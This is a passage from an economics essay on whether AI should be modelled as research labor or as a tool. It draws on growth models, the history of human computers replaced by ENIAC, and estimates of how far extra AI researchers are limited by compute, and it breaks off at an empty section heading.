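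Suitable values for the model are λ = 1, φ = 3, a = 1/3 and n = 1 percent. This φ is close to the estimate by Bloom and colleagues, and a third is roughly capital's share of income. With these values, ideas grow by 0.33 percent a year if people do all the research (b = 0) and by 0.67 percent if machines do all of it (b = 1). Replacing every researcher with a machine therefore doubles long-run growth in output per person, but only from 0.5 to 1 percent a year. Actual growth has been faster than either because the number of researchers has risen much faster than the population.

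The table shows the growth of ideas for other weights of capital in production.

| Machines' weight in research (b) | a = 1/3 | a = 1/2 | a = 2/3 | a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 percent | 0.33 percent | 0.33 percent | 0.33 percent |
| 0.5 | 0.44 percent | 0.50 percent | 0.67 percent | 2.0 percent |
| 0.9 | 0.61 percent | 0.83 percent | 3.3 percent | explosive |
| 1 | 0.67 percent | 1.0 percent | explosive | explosive |

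Even fully automated research leads to explosive growth only if a reaches 2/3, twice its present value. With φ at 3, ideas get harder to find so quickly that research machines can keep up only if the economy is very productive.

Aghion and colleagues distinguish an explosion in which the growth rate rises without bound but stays finite at any date from one in which output becomes infinite in finite time. They conclude that the second kind can occur while people still do some of the tasks, if the feedback is strong enough. Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, pointed out that the last step of the published proof was wrong and supplied a correct one, and Charles Jones's annotated copy of the chapter links to another by ChatGPT. The chapter's example of fully automated research also ends in infinite income, but it assumes that past ideas make new ones easier to find. This corresponds to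 a φ below one here, far from the 3 that Bloom and colleagues' figures suggest.

### Automating production as well

The columns of the table matter as much as the rows, which may surprise people who expect AI to transform growth mainly through science. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed the literature and found that automating production has the more reliable effect. If machines can do everything that workers do, output is

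Y = A × K + B × L

where A now means how many machines a machine can build in a year, and B is the productivity of a worker. Capital can then grow without waiting for people. Rapid growth no longer requires new ideas, though if A also improves, the machines might double their number in one year and triple it in the next. Automating research alone has a less certain effect. It could speed up growth if many machines can usefully work in parallel, or leave growth bounded if something else constrains research.

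Natural resources weaken the result but do not remove it. In a version where land and other fixed resources earn 5 percent of income, automation raises capital's share from 33 to 95 percent, and steady growth becomes more than ten times as fast. With a = 0.95 in the formula above, the threshold for explosive growth would fall to b = 0.15. Trammell and Korinek estimate that natural resources now earn less than 5 percent of income, and they see no appreciable rise in that share. They also think a hard limit on resources is unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future, partly because sunlight brings energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it.

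They also point out that full automation does not require a sharp fall in the cost of machines. If someone can build a machine that does all of a worker's tasks, rising wages eventually make it worth buying. For example, a machine that costs ten times as much as the worker becomes profitable after about 115 years of 2 percent wage growth, even if it never gets cheaper. This argument is valid, but it assumes that such a machine can be built at some price, and it doesn't help predict what will happen in the next twenty years.

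### A better tool compared with a machine that takes over tasks

In the simple model, a better tool increases the effective amount of research capital without changing b, while a machine that takes over research tasks raises b. Suppose b is 0.3 and research equipment becomes ten times as good. The research input doubles at once, and the stock of ideas ends up 31 percent higher than it would have been. Growth then returns to its old rate of 0.39 percent a year. If machines instead take over enough tasks to raise b to 0.6, growth rises to 0.48 percent a year and stays there.

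In this formal version, the contrast between AI and computers looks smaller than it sounds. A permanent gain of 0.08 percentage points in annual growth takes about 320 years to add up to 31 percent. Unless automation brings the economy close to the explosive threshold, a good tool can be worth more than a substitute for researchers over any period people plan for.

Computers, however, kept improving. Aghion and colleagues calculate that the fastest machines became about 100 billion times faster between 1943 and 2016, or roughly 35 percent a year with continuous compounding. In the formula, a tool that improves at rate q adds b × q to n in the numerator. If computing had a weight of only 0.1 in research, ideas would have grown about 1.6 percent a year instead of 0.35. The extra 1.2 points a year is about as much as all TFP growth in US private business since 1950, which would leave no growth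 to attribute to the large rise in the number of researchers.

Either computing has a tiny weight in research, or the model is wrong to keep that weight constant. The second is more plausible, because an input's weight stays constant only when the elasticity of substitution is exactly one. Aghion and colleagues call Moore's Law a possible cautionary tale, because weak links elsewhere may have kept cheap computing from speeding up growth.

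### When the elasticity is below one

If the elasticity of substitution σ between research tasks is above one, machines alone are enough for explosive growth, even if they never take over another task. Since nothing of the kind has happened, Aghion and colleagues treat an elasticity below one as the natural case. Capital per researcher keeps rising, so people become the scarce input, and research eventually depends on

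effective researchers = (1/(1 − β))^(1/(1−σ)) × L

where β is the automated share of research tasks. The multiplier is the one that describes labor's productivity in Jones and Tonetti's model of the whole economy.

Suppose machines take over half of the tasks that researchers still do, and then automation stops. With σ at 0.3, effective research rises 2.7-fold and the stock of ideas eventually becomes 39 percent larger than it would have been, but growth returns to its old rate. Replacing people in half of their remaining work therefore has the same kind of effect as giving them a better tool.

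Long-run growth rises only if automation continues. If machines take over a constant fraction m of the remaining tasks every year,

gA = (n + m/(1 − σ)) / φ

which means that even a constant number of researchers can produce steady growth, as in the laboratory where the human hours per project keep halving.

Aghion and colleagues add the condition, in a footnote, that capital per researcher must grow faster than the multiplier. Otherwise there will not be enough machines for all the tasks they could do. This condition is quite restrictive when φ is 3. Research can grow no faster than the slower of its two inputs, and the table shows the result for σ = 0.3 and the other values used above.

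| Remaining research tasks automated each year | Growth of ideas if machines are always plentiful | Growth of ideas if the economy must accumulate them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 percent | 0.33 percent |
| 0.35 percent | 0.50 percent | 0.50 percent |
| 0.7 percent | 0.67 percent | 0.67 percent |
| 1.7 percent | 1.1 percent | 0.67 percent |
| 4 percent | 2.2 percent | 0.67 percent |

The last two rows use Jones and Tonetti's rates for private business and the computer industry. In the last column, faster automation adds nothing above 0.7 percent, and growth stays at the rate that full automation gives in the simple model. Machines have then replaced people as the scarce input.

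That ceiling is probably too low for AI, because it assumes that research machines grow in number but never improve. If they also improved by 3.6 percent a year, which is the gap between machines and people that Jones and Tonetti measured, the ceiling would be about 3 percent and every row of the middle column would hold. Better machines and continuing automation therefore reinforce each other, and neither does much for long-run growth alone. People who argue that AI is research labor usually stress only automation.

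### Steps that stay slow

A long list of tasks can still contain a few that hardly improve. Benjamin Jones, a Northwestern University economist who co-wrote the chapter with Aghion, returned to this problem in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, summarise his argument as a case of Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of slow-improving activities to take up a growing share of spending. Research steps that are hard to improve become bottlenecks and limit what AI can add.

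To see how much such a bottleneck can matter, suppose people do all the research, and then machines become infinitely fast at nine-tenths of it. With σ at 0.3, research output rises only 2.7-fold if the remaining tenth is left to the researchers already working on it. If the displaced researchers join them and are just as good at it, output rises 27-fold. With φ at 3, the stock of ideas would eventually be 39 percent higher in the first case and three times as high in the second. What the displaced researchers do next therefore matters more than any further improvement in the machines.

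Aghion and colleagues add two limits that would remain even if AI did every task. The first is physical. The laws of thermodynamics cap how much heat a power plant can turn into work, so power plants have become only modestly more efficient while computing speeds soared. The second is the supply of ideas. An AI might escape the burden of knowledge by reading far more than a person could, but if the easy discoveries have gone, a better searcher "would not change what is in the pond".

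Researchers disagree about whether the easy discoveries are gone. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) reviews the estimates. Translated into the φ used here, Bloom and colleagues' figure is 3.1, while Ang and Madsen's study of 26 countries from 1870 to 2010 gives 0.02. Klüppel and Knott (2023) even found a slightly negative value, which would mean that ideas get easier to find. Putting 0.02 into the simple model produces growth of 50 percent a year with no automation, so that estimate can't be right in this setting. Ang and Madsen's own equation avoids the problem by spreading research over a growing number of products. Estimates of φ, which decides whether growth explodes, fall on both sides of the threshold, and the choice of equation seems to matter as much as the data.

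### Models in which AI helps human researchers

Almeida and colleagues asked what AI would do if it stopped short of replacing researchers. They complain that growth models usually treat AI as a way to make research more efficient, without explaining how AI itself improves. They propose three models.

In one model, AI helps researchers rule out dead ends, which raises λ, the return to adding researchers. AI knowledge grows steadily, and λ grows with it. If the number of researchers rises at all, growth eventually becomes infinite, and if the number falls, growth collapses. Growth is steady only if the number stays constant. Population therefore determines which outcome the economy moves toward, while AI affects only how fast it gets there. These extreme results depend on λ rising forever, so that doubling the number of researchers would eventually multiply the flow of ideas a thousandfold,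 which seems implausible.

Another model has two kinds of knowledge, AI and everything else, and progress in each makes researchers in the other more productive. This is a more natural way to model a tool that improves through research. If λ is 1, φ is 3 for both kinds and the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year, each kind of knowledge grows by 0.5 percent a year, compared with 0.33 percent without help from the other. Growth explodes only if the product of the two φ values is one or less. With Bloom and colleagues' estimate of φ for both, the product is over nine.

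In the remaining model, AI makes past discoveries more useful for producing new ones. The parameters determine whether long-run growth depends on population growth or can continue without it. After simulations based on US data, Almeida and colleagues concluded that AI might not be enough to keep accelerating the production of ideas, and that explosive growth would need "very specific and perhaps unlikely" parameter values. A brief burst was possible if AI research overshot its long-run rate.

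The conclusion is reasonable for the AI they had in mind. They wrote in January 2024 and set aside AI that could do all human work as science fiction. Human researchers therefore remain necessary in their models, which is a large part of why growth does not explode. Someone who thinks AI will do most research tasks by itself would accept their algebra but dispute whether it applies. Their models are a better guide to AI that remains a tool, and for that kind of AI the results support the sceptics.

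### Two feedback loops

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* has the strongest result on the other side. It divides research into sectors in which progress in one speeds up progress in others. A better algorithm may speed up chip design, for example, and better chips speed up the search for algorithms. The paper combines this technological feedback loop with an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns to ideas.

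The simple model has only the economic loop, but adding a crude version of the technological one takes a single change. Suppose each new idea improves research machines as much as it improves production:

S = (A × K)^b × L^(1−b)

The condition for explosive growth was λ × b/(1 − a) ≥ φ. It becomes

λ × b × (1 + 1/(1 − a)) ≥ φ

With the earlier numbers, full automation of research now raises the growth of ideas to 2 percent a year instead of 0.67. Growth becomes explosive when a reaches 1/2 rather than 2/3. Together, the two loops are much stronger than the economic loop alone, which helps explain why the paper's results are more dramatic than those of models with one kind of research.

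In the paper's simulation, based on recent trends in AI, full automation of software research and only 5 percent automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years. The 5 percent matters because small changes have large effects near a threshold. In the a = 2/3 column of the first table, growth is 3.3 percent when b is 0.9 and explosive when b is 1.

According to the paper, bottlenecks do not overturn the result as long as automation advances fast enough, which is consistent with the formula for an elasticity below one. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth stays finite. It explodes only if that fraction keeps rising or machines take over every task. Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation also explodes despite weak links, but only after about 40 years, because its feedback loop runs much more slowly.

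The six-year figure deserves the same caution as any date from such a model. It assumes that software research is already fully automated, which is the hardest part, and doesn't include the time needed to get there. It also extends recent trends in AI progress to amounts of research effort far beyond any on record. Still, the result is a serious objection to the view that weak links always make an explosion slow. They do when automation is gradual, and whether it will be gradual is part of the disagreement.

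### A model in which more automation slows discovery

Automating more research can also reduce progress if it weakens the incentive to do ambitious work. In the model by Bazzichi and colleagues, firms innovate by combining existing ideas. Combining similar ideas is easy but adds little, while combining distant ones fails more often but earns more when it works. A successful firm has a monopoly until a rival makes the next discovery. AI does a fixed share of the research tasks, people do the rest, and automation makes distant combinations easier.

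AI also helps the firm's competitors make discoveries. Suppose a discovery earns $100 million a year and the firm discounts future income by 5 percent a year. If a rival displaces the firm after ten years on average, the monopoly is worth 100/(0.05 + 0.1), or about $670 million. If AI halves that time to five years, the value falls to $400 million. In the model, a distant combination also opens more opportunities for other firms, so rivals arrive sooner. Firms may respond to faster competition by choosing safer projects.

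In the baseline simulation, firms become more ambitious until machines do about 80 percent of research tasks, and less ambitious after that. Knowledge still grows faster with every increase in automation, because small discoveries come more often. But if distant ideas open more opportunities and new rivals can enter more easily, growth peaks when machines do about 70 percent of the tasks, and further automation reduces it. More automation can therefore slow discovery in this model, but only for some parameter values, and Bazzichi and colleagues do not estimate the parameters from data.

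Aghion and colleagues describe a similar effect. If people must complete the final step of every innovation and AI keeps shortening the time before a rival replaces that innovation, the return to the human step can fall so far that growth ends. Both results depend on researchers working for monopoly profits, so they probably apply better to pharmaceutical or software companies than to universities, where scientists compete for credit and keep it after someone improves on their discovery.

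The evidence on whether AI makes research less adventurous is mixed. Hao and colleagues found that research topics narrowed, which fits the model but could have other causes. Bazzichi and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Hill and Stein, which found that after AlphaFold2 appeared, basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures increased relative to research on proteins with known structures. In that case, AI drew scientists toward less explored areas.

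### What decides each result

These models show what would follow if machines could substitute for researchers to a given degree, but not whether they will. The share of tasks that AI takes over and the speed at which it does so are assumptions, and Trammell and Korinek explicitly decline to say how likely their scenarios are. The results differ mostly because those assumptions and the values of σ and φ differ. A growth forecast taken from one of these models therefore mainly reflects a view about AI's abilities.

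| Model | Tool or labor | Result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simple model, with φ = 3 and a = 1/3 | Labor in a share b of research tasks | Full automation of research doubles the growth of ideas, to 0.67 percent | Capital's weight in production and how fast ideas get harder to find |
| Aghion and colleagues | Labor in automated tasks, a tool for the people who do the rest | A one-time gain if automation stops, faster steady growth if it continues | The elasticity of substitution and whether any essential task stays slow |
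| Trammell and Korinek | Labor, in production, research or both | Automating production greatly speeds up growth; automating research alone may not | How easily capital replaces labor |
| Almeida and colleagues | A tool that makes human researchers more productive | Explosive growth is possible but unlikely | Population growth and how fast ideas get harder to find |
| Benjamin Jones | Labor in some steps of research | Bottlenecks limit the gain | How much the hardest steps improve |
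| *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* | Labor, in all of software research and 5 percent of other sectors | A singularity within six years in the simulation | Whether the feedback loops outweigh diminishing returns |
| Bazzichi and colleagues | Labor in a fixed share of tasks, a tool for reaching distant ideas | Growth rises with automation in the baseline, but peaks at about 70 percent in another case | How quickly rivals displace a successful firm |

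## What followed when electronic computers replaced human computers

The growth models assume a value for the share of research tasks that machines do. Human computers, who calculated by hand or with a desk machine, are one historical case of machines taking over nearly all of a research occupation. Their work disappeared within a few decades of the first electronic computers. This is the basis of Clancy's objection to premise 1, the claim that computers complemented researchers but could not take their place.

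### The work of a human computer

David Alan Grier's history of the occupation, *When Computers Were Human*, begins with the appearance of Halley's Comet in 1758, according to a review by the Mathematical Association of America. To predict the comet's return, the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut split the calculation with two colleagues. Later organizers divided long calculations among many more people and gave them printed forms to fill in. They often had separate teams do the same sums so they could compare the answers. Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that a human computer follows fixed rules and has no authority to deviate from them. *Before computers, there were these humans*, a review of Grier's book in The Christian Science Monitor, mentions a scientist who measured calculations in "girl hours".

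The largest team was the Mathematical Tables Project, which the US government set up in New York in 1938 to give work to unemployed clerks and bookkeepers. Most of them used only coloured pencils and printed sheets, according to an article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. At its wartime peak the project employed 450 human computers. They produced tables of mathematical functions by hand, a kind of research equipment that let scientists elsewhere look up a value instead of calculating it.

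The best-documented group worked for the US Army during the Second World War. The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory recruited about 200 women to calculate firing tables, which tell gunners how to aim, according to *When Computers Were Women* (Light, 1999). Many of them worked at the University of Pennsylvania. One of the women, Kathleen McNulty, later described the method. She started from the shell's size, speed and angle as it left the gun and worked out where it would be a tenth of a second later, allowing for gravity and the air. She repeated this until the shell reached the ground. Each step took about fifteen multiplications and a square root. Near the speed of sound, where a shell wobbles, the steps could shrink to a hundredth of a second. Every four lines, the women checked their figures with Simpson's rule, a standard formula for adding up a changing quantity.

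Calculating one trajectory took between twenty minutes and several days, depending on the equipment. Lifehacker Australia gives about 40 hours for a desk calculator and 50 minutes for the differential analyzer, a mechanical machine that solved such equations with turning wheels and discs. The website is a weak source, but the 40-hour figure fits McNulty's description. A one-minute flight has 600 steps and requires about 9,000 multiplications, so 40 hours allows 16 seconds for each, including the time to write it down.

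Human computers also worked for the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the forerunner of NASA. In a 1942 memo that Light quotes, NACA said that freeing engineers from calculation was worth more than the computers' salaries. The engineers themselves said the women calculated faster and more accurately than they did. NACA kept its computing pools after the war, and they converted film and instrument traces from test flights into standard units. Dorothy Vaughan, who joined in 1943, later supervised the West Area Computers, a group of African-American women.

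The memo helps explain why electronic computers did not transform research as soon as they arrived. NACA's engineers had already got much of their time back by handing much of their routine calculation to human computers, whom electronic machines later replaced.

### What ENIAC took over

Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania built ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic digital computer, to produce the same firing tables faster. Betty Jean Jennings, one of its programmers, recalled that at the public demonstration in February 1946 it calculated a trajectory in less time than the shell took to fly (Fritz, *The Women of ENIAC*). This is plausible, since ENIAC could do about 350 multiplications a second, or 9,000 in about 25 seconds. On these figures, it was more than 5,000 times as fast as a person with a desk calculator.

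The New York Times reported that ENIAC took 15 seconds to solve a problem that would have taken a trained man several weeks. Light objects that this comparison ignores the time women spent setting up the problem. The original ENIAC did not store its program. People first worked out on paper how to divide a problem among its units, which usually took weeks. They then connected cables and set switches, which could take days.

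The table shows how much this matters if setting up a problem takes 400 hours of work, an invented but reasonable figure.

| Trajectories of the same kind | People with desk calculators | ENIAC, set-up and running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 hours | 400 hours |
| 10 | 400 hours | 400 hours |
| 1,000 | 40,000 hours | 407 hours |

One person with a calculator would have computed a single trajectory ten times as fast as ENIAC. ENIAC was much faster when the same calculation had to be done many times, although its advantage at 1,000 trajectories is about 100-fold, far less than its raw speed suggests. It could therefore replace people only where there was a lot of work and someone had already reduced it to fixed rules. The historian Jon Agar, who compared several fields in *What Difference Did Computers Make?* (2006), likewise stressed the relationship between computerization and the routine scientific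 work that came before it.

ENIAC was a tool for the physicists who used it, because they still had to choose the problem and people had to set up the machine. It was a substitute for the women who calculated trajectories, because it did the task the Army had hired them to do. The simple contrast between computers and AI covers only the first relationship.

### What became of the workers

The Army chose six of the women to program ENIAC, and the selection was somewhat haphazard. Herman Goldstine, the Army's representative on the project, remembered assigning six of the best human computers. Lila Todd, a supervisor, remembered a request to name one person each section could spare. Jennings, the second alternate, got the job because one of the women chosen did not want to give up a nice apartment and the first alternate was on vacation.

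The six learned the machine from its wiring diagrams, and Jennings said that they could trace a fault almost to the individual vacuum tube. Light concludes that it would be hard to call this de-skilling, but the Army regarded programming as clerical work. Some of the six had long careers as programmers. Betty Snyder wrote much of the software for UNIVAC, an early commercial computer, helped to standardize the Fortran programming language, and retired in 1983. Others left within a few years, mostly to marry.

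It is harder to find out what happened to everyone else. Headcounts for the Pennsylvania group range from about 70 to about 100, depending on the year and on who was remembering, well below Light's figure of 200 for the whole laboratory. The Army moved the group to its Maryland base in November 1945, more than a year before it moved ENIAC there, and Todd was one of the few who chose to go. The Mathematical Tables Project shrank even earlier, after the government's work-relief agency dropped it in early 1943, according to NIST, the US standards agency. A smaller project continued with war work, and the Navy funded it after the war. Both groups shrank because work relief or the war ended, before an electronic computer could have replaced them.

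The Army was also still hiring human computers. Homé McAllister started calculating firing tables by hand in July 1946, five months after ENIAC's public debut. More than a year later, her managers moved her to the punched-card machines and then to ENIAC. Even there she kept a desk calculator to prepare test runs, because programmers needed to know the right answer. NASA still had human computers when it put John Glenn into orbit in 1962. The occupation was two centuries old and vanished quickly for its age, but it survived for at least 16 years after a machine thousands of times faster appeared.

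Calculation also continued to occupy a lot of people under other job titles. *Electronic Computers Within the Ordnance Corps* (Kempf, 1961) reports that the Ballistic Research Laboratory's computing section had 122 employees, which was 12 percent of the laboratory's staff and more people than Todd remembered in Philadelphia. They included 51 mathematicians and 15 electronics engineers. Another chapter of this U.S. Army history adds that by 1955 the laboratory's computers could no longer keep up with the demand for ballistic calculations. The Army wanted much more calculation because it had become cheaper.

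### Whether science sped up

Weather forecasting needed more calculation than people could do. In 1922, the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson estimated that forecasting the world's weather would take 64,000 human computers, about 140 times as many as the Mathematical Tables Project ever had. In 1950, researchers from the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton ran the first forecasting problem on ENIAC. McAllister, who worked with them, recalled a joke that ENIAC could make a 24-hour forecast in 25 hours. The researchers had to sort punched cards between runs because the problem was much too big for the machine.

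A weather forecast is of little use if it arrives after the weather, so a modest gain in speed could turn an experimental forecast into one people could use. Hiring more human computers was never a realistic way to forecast fast enough. Electronic computers replaced people who calculated by hand, but in forecasting they also did work that no one had ever been paid to do. Forecasters still needed measurements of the atmosphere and a good theory of how it behaves, which faster arithmetic did not supply.

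In X-ray crystallography, scientists work out a molecule's structure from the pattern of spots that a crystal makes when X-rays pass through it. To turn the spots into a map of the molecule, they have to add up a large number of waves. Crystallographers first did this with printed strips of figures, then with punched-card machines, and from the early 1950s with electronic computers such as EDSAC at Cambridge. John Kendrew's group there used computers to produce the first three-dimensional structure of a protein, myoglobin, in the late 1950s.

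But faster calculation alone would not have been enough. The diffraction spots show how strong each wave is but not how the waves line up. Recovering the missing information took a laboratory method that involved adding heavy atoms to the crystals, which researchers also had to grow. Computing removed one limit on the field, and its progress then depended on laboratory work.

Historians disagree about how deeply computers changed research. *It's Computers, Stupid* (2017) finds that better hardware was necessary for economists' recent turn toward applied work but cannot explain it alone. It suggests that the most profound effect may have been to blur the boundary between theory and applied research. Ensmenger (2012) argues that the computer changed what scientists did in the laboratory, and so should not be treated as just the most convenient tool for the same tasks. He may well be right,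 but scientific practice can change without a change in the pace of discovery.

Aldighieri and Malpassi found that publications rose by about 31 percent in the most calculation-heavy subfields, which is closer to a measure of pace. If computers made calculation free, a gain of that size implies that calculation had accounted for 24 percent of research costs if the elasticity of substitution was 0.5, or 47 percent if it was 0.3. Both estimates are rough, because papers are an imperfect measure of research and the first computers did not make calculation free.

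These gains would be difficult to see in national statistics. They were largest in a few fields, and some of the main results, such as weather forecasts and weapons designs, have no market price, so they would not show up as productivity. In ENIAC's first large calculation, in late 1945, physicists from Los Alamos used a million punched cards to test a design for a thermonuclear weapon, and learned within a month that it had several flaws. This was a big step for their project but had no obvious effect on output per hour elsewhere in the economy.

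### What the replacement was worth

The history counts against the simple version of premise 1. If research labor is work that only people can do, calculation was research labor in 1930 but no longer was by 1970. People now classify it as a job for equipment because machines took it over. Computers look like mere tools today partly because they replaced people so successfully. People may one day classify writing code or reading the literature the same way.

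Defenders of the contrast can reply that machines replaced people in one narrow task, a small part of the cost of research. Suppose calculation made up 20 percent of that cost, an invented figure that is probably too high for science as a whole. By the cost-share formula, with an elasticity of 0.5, a machine that did it perfectly would produce a one-time 25 percent increase in research output. With Erdil and Besiroglu's value for the long-run effect of research on TFP, this would eventually make TFP about 7 percent higher. Spread over 40 years, that is less than 0.2 percentage points of growth a year, too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations, so growth could look flat even though machines had completely replaced human computers.

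The reply infers the importance of calculation from its cost, but human computers were cheap partly because employers underpaid them. The Army put women with mathematics degrees on a "subprofessional" grade. If human computers earned less than their work was worth, their share of the cost understates how much research depended on them, and the gain from replacing them would have been larger than 25 percent.

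Output would also have risen more, by about 56 percent instead of 25, if all the human computers had moved to the other research tasks and done them as well as the people already there. The life stories Fritz collected suggest this seldom happened. Several of the women had degrees in mathematics and became excellent programmers, but the Army and the university did not treat them as future scientists, and many left work when they married or had children. Some of the potential gain was therefore lost for social reasons that better machines could not have fixed.

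On this account, AI differs from ENIAC in the range of tasks it can take over. At an elasticity of 0.5, machines that perfected half of research tasks would double research output, and machines that perfected 90 percent would raise it tenfold. Preparing a task for AI also takes less work. Scientists had to spell out every step for ENIAC, which was worth doing only for work they repeated many times, but they can describe a new task to an AI agent in ordinary language. AI could therefore be used for the many small, one-off research jobs that earlier computers left to people. This makes it very plausible that the two technologies differ in degree, but it doesn't show how many of those jobs AI will do well enough.

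Nobody knows how fast science would have moved without electronic computers. They spread while governments and companies were hiring far more researchers and each advance was taking more and more research effort. Jones may be right that computers kept growth from slowing, but the national figures would look the same if computers had contributed little. Comparing university subjects that relied on calculation with subjects that did not comes closer to an answer, but it misses any benefit that reached both equally, such as better weather forecasts or cheaper aircraft.

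## Whether more AI researchers need more computing power and equipment

Finding myoglobin's structure required crystals as well as calculation, and research by AI may run into similar limits. Even if AI counts fully as research labor and a company can run as many AI researchers as it likes, they still have to test their ideas, which requires chips in AI research and laboratories in most other sciences. If the amount of equipment does not grow, the gain from adding AI researchers depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research labor and research equipment.

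Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replaced each employee, while computing power for experiments grew only at its usual rate. Research labor would increase 900-fold, but they guessed that progress would be only 2 to 20 times as fast. Most named the time that experiments take to run as the main limit, and one said there was already a backlog waiting for chips. Small experiments would speed up most, because writing the code takes longer than running it. But some methods work only at scale. For example, training on human ratings might not improve GPT-2, though it works for GPT-3 and GPT-4. The sample was small and came from the interviewers' own networks, and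 AI wrote far less of these companies' code then than it does now.

### How much a shortage of chips would matter

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calculates the pace of progress in AI software with a formula that gives chips and research labor equal weights, like the earlier example with computing and labor. If σ is below one, that pace can never exceed 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times today's, however many researchers the company adds. The table shows the pace as a multiple of today's when labor grows and the chips stay the same.

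| Growth in research labor | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000-fold | 2.0 | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5.7 | 32 | No limit |

In this formula, the interviewees' answers of 2 to 20 correspond to a σ between 0.5 and about 0.93, which covers most of the disputed range.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett take the pessimistic side in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They cite an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labor and capital in US manufacturing. If AI research is similar, they argue, progress in software alone would stall before AI became ten times as efficient, though they concede that no good estimate exists for AI research. They also found that, of the software fields they compared, AI had both the fastest growth in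 computing for experiments and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter a great deal, but as they say, it does not show whether researchers could replace experiments.

### What share of research spending goes to equipment

Equal weights are an assumption too. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, estimated the weights for deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. They collected 151 computer-vision models published between 2012 and 2021, estimated the computing each one used, and measured how far it improved on the models that researchers then treated as the baseline. To measure research labor, they trained a neural network on about 49,000 machine-learning papers. It turned the authors' track records into a single number that predicted citations and the standing of the journal.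 They then fitted

growth of ideas ∝ S^γ × C^β

where S is research labor and C is computing, at a given level of technology. Pooling both kinds of vision task, they found a γ of 0.28 to 0.30 and a β of 0.15 to 0.18. Ten times the research labor with the same computing would therefore make progress about twice as fast. Ten times the computing with the same labor would make it 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast.

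An efficient laboratory with these exponents would spend 34 to 37 percent of its money on computing. US universities spend about 4 percent of their direct research budgets on equipment and software, and even physics and materials science spend about 15 percent. The difference matters if σ is below one. With σ at 0.5, the earlier cost-share formula implies that unlimited research labor could raise output 25-fold where equipment is 4 percent of costs, but less than threefold where it is 35 percent. So the field where AI researchers seem most likely to arrive first could also be the first to run short of equipment. The university figure understates the physical limits on research, though, because it leaves out the time that work with cells and patients takes.

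The study provides little evidence about σ, because its equation sets σ to one. Besiroglu and colleagues report a separate check that supports this value. They are also optimistic about the heavy use of computing, since the number of chips can grow faster than the number of scientists. They estimated that if all US research became as dependent on computing as deep learning, productivity growth would be 1.7 to 2 times its average of the past 70 years. They have since revised the paper, so these figures from the 2022 version may not be final.

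### Two opposite estimates from the same companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ directly from how many more chips per researcher companies bought as chips became cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Their 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 cover headcount, wages, chip rental prices and training compute.

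Measuring research computing in raw calculations, they found a σ of 2.58, which would let AI researchers make up for a shortage of chips quite easily. They then measured it in "frontier experiments", the number of test runs a company can afford at the size of its largest models, and σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments grows too.

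A hypothetical company shows how one history can produce both results. Over several years, chips become ten times cheaper relative to wages. The company hires ten times as many researchers, buys 1,000 times as much research computing, and trains models 1,000 times as large.

| | Raw computing | Frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price relative to wages | One-tenth | 100 times as high |
| Amount per researcher | 100 times as much | One-tenth |
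| Implied σ | 2 | 0.5 |

In the first column, chips got cheaper and the company bought far more of them per researcher, so it looks as if it substituted chips for researchers. In the second, a full-size experiment became 100 times more expensive because models grew faster than chip prices fell. The company cut experiments per researcher only tenfold, which would be expected if researchers could not easily do without them. The right column depends on whether researchers can learn about the full-size model from a test at a thousandth of its size.

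The data are too weak to settle this. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research computing was always one-third of training computing, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant, so they warn that their second estimate "could be badly wrong." When the size of training runs is held constant, that regression can detect only whether headcount moved with wages and chip prices. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a different estimate, that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10 percent. That would make research computing nine times training computing instead of one-third. A constant error in the ratio would not change σ, but a ratio that drifted over the decade would.

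The first estimate is also fragile. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onward and to 0.89 with another way of pricing chips. Whitfill and Wu describe all their variants as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below one, the most important threshold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they co-wrote a year later, calls their findings inconclusive. It proposes that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing and compare their progress. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

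### Why a shortage of chips might come late

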